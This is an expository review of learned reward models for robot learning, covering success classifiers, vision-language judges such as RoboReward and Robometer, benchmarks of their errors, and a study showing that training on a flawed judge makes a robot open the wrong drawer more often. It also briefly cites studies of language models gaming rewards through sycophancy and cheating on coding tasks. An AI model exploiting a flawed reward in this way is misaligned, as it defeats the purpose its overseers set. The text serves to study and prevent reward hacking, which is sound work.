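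A frozen classifier also loses accuracy when the room changes. Zhang and colleagues changed the scene twice while a small arm learned to push a piece of candy. They compared the original classifier's outputs with the operator's confirmations of success, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positives and negatives so that guessing scores 50%. The frozen classifier's score fell to about 46% on this task and to about 40% on a longer one, putting a medicine box away.

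The tempting solution is to let the classifier label new images itself and learn from them. But if it wrongly accepts a plug on the rim, that picture becomes a positive example, the next version accepts it with more confidence, and the policy receives more reward for it. EvoHIL rules this out with a simple rule for the labels:

label = 1 if a person confirmed success at that moment, otherwise 0

The label stays 0 even when the classifier's output has just triggered a reward. Three further safeguards slow down any damage. A new version of the classifier must reach 92% balanced accuracy on held-out labels. The working classifier then moves only a tenth of the way towards the new version. The software also leaves the rewards it has already stored unchanged.

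With these updates, agreement on the candy task recovered after both scene changes and ended at about 96%. On the medicine-box task, it dropped to about 65% after one change and ended at about 91%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the test images could include ones the classifier had trained on.

The measure has a deeper limitation, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If q is the chance that the operator confirms a success when there is one, then:

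probability of a confirmation = q × probability of success

The classifier learns the left-hand side. If the operator is slow, distracted or sees some successes less clearly than others, q varies from image to image, and real successes are labelled 0. This can also happen when a good classifier recognises a success first and ends the episode, because the operator may then never press the button. These errors mostly make the classifier too strict, which is safer than being too lenient, but it is the same fault as in VICE, where the robot's real successes also served as negatives.

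The policies' results provide a more direct test. Under changed lighting, the full system pushed the candy correctly in 93% of trials and put the medicine box away in 73%, compared with 70% and 47% without the classifier updates. Each figure comes from one selected policy, tested over 60 trials for the full system and 30 for the version without updates, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the full system did better on both tasks.

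## Using a general vision-language model as the judge

A success classifier judges one task, so every new task needs new images and more training. A vision-language reward model avoids this by scoring a video of robot behaviour against a written instruction. To switch from inserting a plug to opening a drawer, a builder changes the instruction and keeps the same model. The builder doesn't need to attach markers or calibrate sensors, though the camera still has to show the outcome.

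### From a video and an instruction to a score

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two judges of this kind, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, by adapting an open vision-language model called Qwen3-VL. The judge receives the instruction and a video of a whole attempt, and answers with a single grade:

| Grade | State of the scene at the end of the video |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed |
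| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but the result breaks major requirements |
| 4 | Nearly right, with one minor requirement missing |
| 5 | The result meets every requirement |

They chose five grades after experiments in simulation, where policies learned faster from a network that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. A continuous progress score worked about as well as five grades, but people find grades easier to apply consistently.

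Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, also started from Qwen3-VL but built a judge that scores every frame. For each frame, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that it is complete. Given two videos, it also estimates which one does the task better. To estimate progress, the network spreads probabilities q₁ to q₁₀ over ten fixed values z₁ to z₁₀ and takes the average:

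progress = z₁q₁ + z₂q₂ + … + z₁₀q₁₀

In a successful demonstration with T frames, the training label for frame t is t/T. Failed attempts have no such label, because progress may rise and fall along the way. The network can still learn from a failed attempt by comparing it with a successful demonstration of the same task, which is better, so nobody has to give the failure a number. The network's training collection, RBM-1M, holds more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and includes many failures.

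### Making failures out of successes

Public robot recordings are mostly successful demonstrations, so both teams created extra negative examples from them. Lee and colleagues sampled up to 1,200 recordings from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of about a million demonstrations, and gave them all a grade of 5. They then changed some instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on a stove becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos short before the task was finished. Another model discarded examples whose grade did not fit. Together with human-scored attempts from RoboArena, a project that tests robot policies at several sites, the remaining examples made a training set of 45,072.

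Some of Robometer's training pairs combine one instruction with videos of two different tasks, and the video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress label of 0 throughout. Other pairs include a demonstration played partly in reverse, with progress labels that fall as the video runs backwards. Removing the reversed videos reduced performance more than removing any other kind of pair.

These negatives can differ from real failures. In a reversed video, an object may rise from the table into the gripper, whereas a real dropped object falls. Changing the instruction usually changes the whole task, but a real failure may involve only one wrong detail, such as putting the right object in the wrong bowl.

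An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They measured the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one:

error = (|r̂₁ − r₁| + … + |r̂_N − r_N|) / N

Here r̂ is the predicted grade, r is the correct grade and N is the number of videos. Training without the artificial negatives raised the 4-billion-parameter model's error on the full benchmark from 0.85 to 1.45. But on the RoboArena videos, where the failures are real, the error was 0.80 without the artificial negatives and 0.81 with them. All the benchmark's other failures came from changed instructions and shortened videos, so much of the overall improvement may come from the similarity between training and test examples.

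### Learning from the scores on real robots

That benchmark has 2,831 human-checked videos from 14 kinds of robot. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.67, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.85 for the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. In simulation, policies trained with more accurate versions of the judge also performed better (correlation 0.83).

Both teams then used their judges to improve existing policies on real arms. The table combines their results, and each number comes from 20 trials. Lee and colleagues ran the first two tasks with the larger RoboReward model, and the Robometer team ran the other two with the smaller one.

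| Task | Before training | Person's reward | RoboReward | Robometer | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | Not tested | 10% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | Not tested | 45% |
| Move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 20% | Not tested | 55% | 85% | Not tested |
| Put corn in a pot, then put on the lid | 20% | Not tested | 20% | 70% | Not tested |

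Neither judge had any extra training on these tasks. In the bowl task, the robot practised for about 40 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene. The reward at each step was:

r_t = p_t − 1 before success, and r_t = p_t at success

Here p_t is the judge's progress estimate. A robot earns at most about zero per step for hovering near the goal but can earn nearly 1 for finishing, so partial credit doesn't make hovering worthwhile.

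Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also checked each judge's reports of success during training on the bowl task. RoboReward reported 51 successes, of which 45 were false positives. It often gave the top grade when the robot had picked up something other than the bowl. Robometer reported 18 successes, all real. In the corn task, the robot tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often graded this as complete. The policy trained on these grades often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack.

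The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which is designed to grade a finished attempt once. Here, a top grade could end the attempt early, so the judge had more chances to give a false positive. Even so, its errors were systematic. It rewarded well-executed movements and gave too little weight to which object the instruction named.

### How accurate are the latest judges?

In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) compared how well recent judges could tell whether a robot had completed its task. His model, RoboJev-27B, receives ten frames and the final image from any additional camera. It computes a probability of success from its scores for the answers "true" and "false". The table gives balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50%.

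| Judge | Images it receives | Familiar robot (268 attempts) | Unfamiliar labs and robots (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | Ten frames, plus final views | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model it started from | Ten frames, plus final views | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Four frames | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Four frames | 91.9% | 73.9% |
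| Robometer-4B | Full video | 67.7% | 59.8% |

Training on robot data clearly helped RoboJev on the familiar robot but not in unfamiliar settings. No judge in the table reached 80% in those settings, so a builder with a new robot should expect the judge to be wrong at least one time in five on average, until tests on that robot show otherwise.

Robometer's low accuracy is partly due to its threshold. In the unfamiliar settings, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 82% of the time, but a threshold of 0.5 separated the two groups poorly. RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable there, as their average gap from the actual success rate grew from about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot to 15. A builder therefore needs some labelled attempts from the new robot to set the threshold, even if the judge needs no further training.

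RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second to judge an attempt and costs roughly 19 cents in computing time per thousand attempts, far less than an operator. But 65 of the 200 public videos that a person labelled for the test did not show clearly whether the robot had succeeded, and Chen left them out of the accuracy figures. He has not yet trained a policy on RoboJev's scores.

### What the judges give credit for

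An accuracy figure doesn't show which cues a judge relies on, because the right movement, the right object and the passing of time all occur together in a successful attempt. Liang, Lin and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to separate these cues. Its 1,117 videos come from learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, so the failures are real.

For each task, the team wrote down the conditions that earn credit, such as a particular object reaching a particular place. Annotators reviewed each attempt frame by frame and marked when a condition was met or lost. A program then used these marks to calculate the true progress at every moment. If a robot places a cup and later knocks it off the table, the true progress falls.

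The team then grouped videos into suites that each target one kind of mistake. One of these tests what happens when the decisive view is missing, as described earlier. The other three work as follows:

- **Movement without effect.** A robot sweeps a rag across a table but leaves the stain, or presses a switch that doesn't flip. A successful attempt should score higher than one with only the movement.
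- **Wrong object or destination.** The robot grasps, carries and releases an object smoothly, but the object or its destination doesn't match the instruction. This suite also includes missed objects and steps in the wrong order.
- **Achievement later lost.** The robot meets a condition and then undoes it. The score should fall when this happens.

The tests check only the order or direction of scores, so judges with very different outputs can be compared. The 27 judges were 19 versions of models designed for robots, seven general models, and Jev 1.14, which chooses between fixed answers.

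The best judges were good at comparing finished attempts. The attempt to which GPT-6.1 Sol, Jev 1.14 or Flora-Rewarder gave the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. On the first two suites, GPT-6.1 Sol, Flora-Rewarder and Robometer gave few failed attempts a final score as high as that of a typical completed one. Three other judges gave scores that high to half or more of the failed attempts.

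Scoring each moment was much harder, especially when the robot chose the wrong destination. The general models detected many drops and failed releases. But when a wrong placement reduced progress, they were barely more likely to report a decline than at any other time. Judges designed for robots did somewhat better, though each missed at least half of these declines. A drop is visible as a setback in the video alone, but a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge compares the destination with the instruction.

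Lost achievements were easier to detect, and Robometer caught more than half of them. In one attempt to put books back, the robot knocked over the whole shelf after almost 20 seconds, and true progress dropped to zero. Of nine judges whose scores the team plotted, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two others ended with higher scores than before.

The judge's accuracy also depends on how it is asked. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two moments at a time, it detected 36% of the falls, but only a third of the falls it reported were real. When it scored the whole video in order, it detected 24%, and about three quarters of its reports were real. A builder might prefer the first method for catching setbacks quickly and the second for limiting false alarms.

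### A clock beats every judge

The usual test of a progress score is value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how closely the scores in a successful video rise with time:

VOC = average correlation between the score at time t and t itself

A good judge should do well on this test, but so can a method that ignores the video. Liang, Lin and colleagues included a control that reported only the fraction of time elapsed, and it had a perfect VOC of 1, higher than any judge.

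They also measured how well the final scores ranked different attempts at the same task:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The clock gives every attempt the same final score, so it never orders a pair correctly and its τ is 0. The table's last column is the F1 score for falls in progress, one of the two scores that make up the Macro-F1 in the camera tests.

| Judge | VOC | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Detecting falls (F1) |
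|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.522 | 0.390 | 0.236 |

RoboReward has a much higher VOC than RynnValue but is far worse at detecting falls, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

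Training labels are one likely reason why many judges track elapsed time. If every demonstration moves steadily towards success and the label is t/T, a network can do well by estimating how long the robot has been working. Robometer's reversed videos and comparisons with failures make this shortcut less effective. Adding failed attempts to its training data left VOC at about 0.94 but raised τ from 0.54 to 0.64 on videos from unfamiliar settings, so VOC alone would not have shown the benefit.

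A reward that tracks elapsed time gives a robot credit just for continuing to act. Failing and successful attempts earn almost the same reward along the way, so the policy gets little training signal favoring success until the final judgment of whether the attempt succeeded.

### The same video in different words

The written instruction is also part of the measurement channel, and changing its wording can change the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 videos and 21,673 reworded instructions. The rewordings replaced words with synonyms, rearranged the sentence, or switched between describing the action and describing the desired result. Three language models checked each version, and the team discarded it if any model found a difference in meaning.

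When the rewording switched between action and result, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 61% of videos both a failing grade (1 or 2) and a passing grade (4 or 5). GPT-5.1 did this for 30% of videos and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 16%. The RoboReward models did it less often, at 9% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger one, but the videos came from RoboReward's own benchmark, so they resemble its training data. Newer general models may be more consistent than the ones in this test. However, larger models within the same family were no more consistent, and adding explicit reasoning helped some models and hurt others.

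This inconsistency went along with worse decisions. Jeung and colleagues had each judge choose the best of 20 attempts, then measured how far the chosen attempt fell short of the best available one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's choices fell short by 1.33 grades on average, barely better than the 1.40 for random choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell short by only 0.58, although the two models had the same average error in their grades. Jeung and colleagues did not train policies on the scores, so the effect on learning is unknown. A training run usually keeps one instruction throughout, which avoids contradictory rewards within the run, but a poorly worded instruction could lead the judge to make the same mistake every time.

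Averaging the scores over several wordings reduced the problem, at the cost of more queries. They also trained a model with a penalty for inconsistency:

loss = prediction error + λ × variance of the scores across wordings

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Contradictions after switching between action and result occurred in 20% of videos for a model with no reward training and 6% for the model trained with the penalty. The smaller RoboReward model, built on the same base model without such a penalty, had a rate of 9%, so most of the improvement may come from ordinary training on robot videos.

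### The argument for recording failures

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) argues that these judges are too generous because they have seen too few real robot failures. It compares three judges with human evaluators on pairs of RoboArena attempts, counting how often each judge preferred the same attempt as the humans. Guessing would give 0.5. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, but only 0.52 to 0.62 for using tools.

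The judges tended to reward visible progress and miss how the robot achieved it. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and put it on the table but hit a bowl it had been instructed to avoid. All three judges gave high scores. In another, two judges kept raising their scores while nuts spilled outside the plate.

Tian and colleagues then gave one judge examples of failure before it scored new videos. The judge was GPT-5 with a prompt for estimating progress. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding real failure videos improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. On harder tasks such as pouring and tool use, agreement improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for each moment of the failure. The examples came from the same tasks the judge was tested on, so the improvement would probably be smaller on a new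 task.

They consider the objection that general models have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet, and reply that such videos rarely show robots and don't come with human judgments of how serious each mistake is. They also consider the objection that the judges lack force and touch readings, and reply that people could judge the attempts without those readings. This is only a partial answer, because a person running the trial may have seen the scene from angles that the cameras missed.

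A third objection is that if judges reported their uncertainty, builders wouldn't need to collect costly failures. The reply, which is convincing, is that nobody can measure a judge's false-positive rate without failures. A final alternative is to write exact rules for success. Tian and colleagues see such rules as useful alongside learned judges but hard to extend to every task.

Laboratories could collect failure data without causing accidents by keeping and sharing recordings of the failures that already happen during testing and normal use. Robometer's results support using such data, since adding failed attempts improved its rankings. VLAC-Cut, a judge trained on attempts with failures and recoveries, was better at detecting lost progress than any other single-camera robot judge in RRM-Bench-1K. But it still missed most cases in which a robot lost something it had achieved, and it scored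 half the failed attempts in the first two suites as high as a typical success. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore suggest labelling failures by cause and checking the object and destination separately from the movement.

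## Testing a reward before training a policy on it

Measuring how accurately a judge such as Robometer or RoboReward scores recorded videos does not show what a policy will do after thousands of attempts to raise the score. Wan and colleagues describe that question as "largely undeveloped" in robotics. In practice, builders rely on testing whether the judge scores successful attempts above failed ones and watching whether the success rate rises during training.

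Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL) found in *CRITICHACK* that a reward can pass both checks even when training on it makes the robot act on the wrong object more often. They also derived a rule for predicting this from the starting policy's attempts, so a builder can apply it before training.

### Opening the wrong drawer

The main task uses a simulated cabinet and the instruction "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a wrong-object failure is an attempt that fails the task but opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. These labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the judge never receives.

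The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Five training runs used as their reward the probability of success that Robometer estimated at the end of each attempt. Five others used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run took 5,040 attempts. The table shows the changes in percentage points for these runs and for three runs with each of two other rewards.

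| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Chance could explain the 1.6-point increase, but not the increases of about 11 points. Both outcomes rose in every Robometer run. The Robometer and completion runs shared the same task, starting policy and learning algorithm, so the reward must have caused the difference. Other definitions of a wrong-object failure, with thresholds from 5 to 50 mm, gave similar results.

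The reward published for Robometer's bowl task stops an attempt when the probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. It also accepted those failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for real successes. Because the reward subtracts a penalty for every step, opening the wrong drawer received a higher reward than opening the right one.

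Even the rise in success overstates the improvement. Across eight Robometer runs, about half of the extra successes also opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm. With the completion signal, about a quarter did.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. They did not train the policies any further. Each row in the table covers 120 trials.

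| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The difference in success between the two trained policies could easily be due to chance.

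### Why both checks passed

AUROC is a common measure of how well a judge separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which many builders would accept. When the only failures included were wrong-object failures, its AUROC was 0.539, hardly better than guessing.

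The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure:

overall AUROC = w · (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − w) · (AUROC against other failures)

Here w is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer, which was 72 out of 424, or 0.17. Most of the other failures made little progress, and Robometer separated them from successes easily, with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall AUROC is therefore 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. On these attempts, a judge that scored every wrong-object failure above every success, but matched Robometer on the other failures, would still have an overall AUROC of 0.76. On a second cabinet layout, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372) but still had an overall AUROC of 0.813.

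To find out what determined Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues rescored the same pictures with different instructions. Attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.68 under "open the middle drawer", 0.75 under "open the top drawer" and 0.01 under "pick up the cup". The score therefore depended on the kind of action but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward had the same fault.

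The mismatched pairs of instructions and videos that Liang and colleagues used to train Robometer may explain this. In most of these pairs, the instruction and the video probably differ in the action as well as the object, so a network can learn to reject them without checking the object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding negatives in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

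The second check passed because success did rise. Across five runs on the second layout, 302 test attempts that had failed before Robometer training, in ways other than wrong-object failure, succeeded after it. Another 189 changed from those other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed from wrong-object failure to success. Training mostly turned attempts that had achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, whether or not it was the right one.

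Many reward failures are easier to notice than the one in the drawer task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language reward produced so many false positives on a nut-assembly task that the trained policy could not do the task at all. Counting successes would reveal that failure, but in the drawer task the same count would make training appear to be going well.

### Low error without low regret

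Regret is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for the general point that low prediction error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret.

The drawer numbers show how this can happen. Wrong-object failures should have scored 0 but received 0.61 on average. They made up only 14.1% of the starting policy's attempts, so they added about 0.09 (0.141 × 0.61) to the average error. If training made these failures more common, they would add more.

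A limit on the largest error does provide a guarantee. Suppose the learned reward is within ε of the true reward on every possible attempt. Let π* be the policy with the highest true reward and π̂ the policy with the highest learned reward. Then:

true reward of π* ≤ learned reward of π* + ε ≤ learned reward of π̂ + ε ≤ true reward of π̂ + 2ε

The regret is therefore at most 2ε. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a related limit on regret for systems that generate several candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. This limit grows with the reward model's largest error. But nobody can measure the largest error over everything a robot might do, so it is more practical for a builder to ask which errors training will make common.

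In some problems, the regret of a score can be calculated exactly before any search is run. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) did this for an easily computed score on a design task, then ran searches to raise the score. Measured against a reference for which the calculated regret was 0.771, the observed regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the search became stronger. When the same designs were measured against a second reference, for which the calculated regret was zero, the observed regret fell from 0.313 to 0.199. Stronger optimisation was harmful only where the score had a fault to exploit. A robot has too many possible attempts to list, so Luo and colleagues work from a sample of what the starting policy does.

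### Which outcomes become more common

Their rule comes from a standard model of limited training, in which the policy gains from higher reward but pays a penalty for moving away from where it started:

maximise E_p[r] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀(τ) is the probability that the starting policy produces the attempt τ, p(τ) is the probability after training, and r(τ) is the score. KL(p ‖ p₀) is the average of log(p/p₀) under the new policy, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. β sets the size of the penalty, so a large β means weak optimisation.

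Setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives:

r(τ) − β · log(p(τ)/p₀(τ)) = constant

and therefore:

p(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this model, training multiplies the frequency of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so the result is called an exponential tilt.

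For weak optimisation, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Adding up all the attempts in an outcome class c, such as wrong-object failures, then gives:

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β]

Here r̄_c is the mean score of the class and r̄ is the mean score of all attempts. A class becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than the average attempt. That average is low when most attempts achieve little.

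In the drawer task, for example, the mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so other failures averaged about 0.18. The table uses 1/β = 2.

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | exp(2 × score) | Predicted share after | Measured share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25% |
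| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 48% |

Each predicted share is the starting share times its factor, divided by the sum of these products, which is about 2.08. For wrong-object failures, this is 0.141 × 3.39 / 2.08 = 0.23.

This calculation gives every attempt in a class the same score and uses an illustrative value of 1/β, so the close match is partly luck. Luo and colleagues instead weighted each of the 512 attempts by its own score and chose β to match the rise in reward during training. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across eight training runs, the average rises were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

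The direction of these predictions is more reliable than their size. Reweighting can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas real training also creates new ones. For one of the other rewards, the formula predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the measured gain was 16 points.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) had already derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. They tested it by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This made agreement more common on questions where agreeing answers scored higher on average, and less common on the rest. Luo and colleagues extended the test to full reinforcement learning and made their predictions before training.

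Under strong optimisation, the mean score matters less, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring attempts. On the second layout, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts had opened the wrong drawer. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues froze a policy that generates its movements from random noise, and let training choose only which of 24 fixed noise sequences it used. In two of these runs, training settled on the highest-scoring sequences. In one, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In the other, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 and successes fell from 10 to 4. A builder would notice successes falling like this, but under weaker optimisation successes and wrong-object failures rise together, so a builder who counted only successes would not notice the problem.

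### A check in four steps

The rule needs only attempts from the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a test to run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward under consideration.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

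In their studies, the check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can label the attempts automatically. On a real robot, a person can feasibly label videos of a few hundred attempts, but not of every attempt in training. On 120 real trials of the starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials, so the check would have flagged the problem from real video too.

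The fourth step depends on which attempts an outcome can replace as the policy changes. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall mean. In their second task, a simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly picked a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped two similar cubes, the arm kept reaching for the same place and so stacked the other one. If the policy shifts towards one position, stacks of one cube directly replace stacks of the other, so the comparison is instead with the mean score of the successful stacks.

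Robometer scored a stack higher when the arm had taken the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would become more common if a near-red decoy was in the second position, but not if the target was there. Their third arrangement put the target in the first position and trained the policy with both near-red and blue decoys. Robometer scored stacks of the target clearly higher than stacks of a blue decoy. Because the policy chose the same position for both decoy colours, they predicted that this difference would outweigh the effect of position and wrong-object stacks would not increase.

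All three predictions held. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the flagged arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two, where success reached 88% and 84%. The table lists the results for both tasks, including those for a repaired reward that puts unnamed objects back before scoring.

| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Mean score they compete with | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after |
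|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
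| Stacking, target in second position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | About 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, repaired reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% → 0% |

The row with the target in the second position shows that the wrong comparison can raise a false alarm. Wrong-object stacks in that row scored 0.52, well above the overall mean of 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawers would have flagged a problem that wasn't there. On a new task, a builder may need a small experiment, such as swapping the cubes, to learn which outcomes the policy can substitute for one another.

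The team made seven of the nine predictions before training and the other two, for Robometer on the two drawer layouts, afterwards. This is good evidence, but it comes from the people who devised the rule and covers two simulated tasks, only one of which they tested on a real robot.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how much damage to expect. The first three drawer rewards had gaps of 0.29, 0.16 and 0.07, yet each raised wrong-object failures by about 11 points. Studies of language models that learn to cheat on coding and arithmetic tasks found similar limits. In 33 of 39 runs, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, correctly predicted from the starting state whether training would suppress cheating, but the size of their measure did not show which training design would work best. A check on the starting policy also does not show how soon a problem will take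 over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that a model that cheated more often at the start did not necessarily reach cheating in half its attempts sooner, because the timing also depended on the training settings and chance.

A more basic limitation is that someone has to name the outcome classes in advance. If the arm sometimes scored well by blocking the camera, and nobody had thought of this, the second step would group those attempts with the other failures, whose low average would hide them. The check also misses any behaviour that the starting policy doesn't produce during the check. A behaviour absent from 512 independent attempts could still occur up to about 0.6% of the time (at 95% confidence), which may be often enough for training to find it.

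Watching the failures with the highest scores would catch some of these cases without a list of classes. Asking an operator about the images a classifier scores highest uses the same idea. Wan and colleagues propose going further by searching for inputs that the judge wrongly accepts, though they say no one in robotics has yet done this for a learned judge.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

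If the check flags a reward, training on it less is not enough. On the second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues measured the policy every ten rounds of training. Wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, and success by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4. Stopping early would have meant fewer wrong-object failures, but it would also have lost most of the gain in success.

Changing the instruction at scoring time does not work either. Subtracting each attempt's score under "open the top drawer" from its score under "open the middle drawer" ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer hardly distinguishes the drawers.

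Their repair changes the pictures instead. After each simulated attempt, the software goes back to the eight moments that Robometer scores. At each one, it returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders the picture again. If the robot opened the upper drawer, Robometer receives pictures in which that drawer never moved. In the notation f(h(s)), the judge f stays the same, but the reading h no longer contains the movement that wrongly raised the score.

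This re-rendered reward passed the check on both tasks. In the drawer task, it lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and barely changed the score of successes. When three policies were trained on it, their success rate rose by 14.1 points and their rate of wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's completion signal. In the flagged stacking arrangement, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the trained policies made no wrong-object stacks. On the real arm, the drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

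Two control experiments help explain why it works. Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, failed badly in the drawer task. The starting policy had moved another drawer more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule would have given those no reward. Training on the rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

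The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator, because nobody can move a real drawer back in a recording of a past attempt. The software also has to know which objects the instruction names. Because the altered pictures show every other object untouched, the reward cannot penalise a robot for knocking one over. If that matters, the builder needs to measure the other objects separately.

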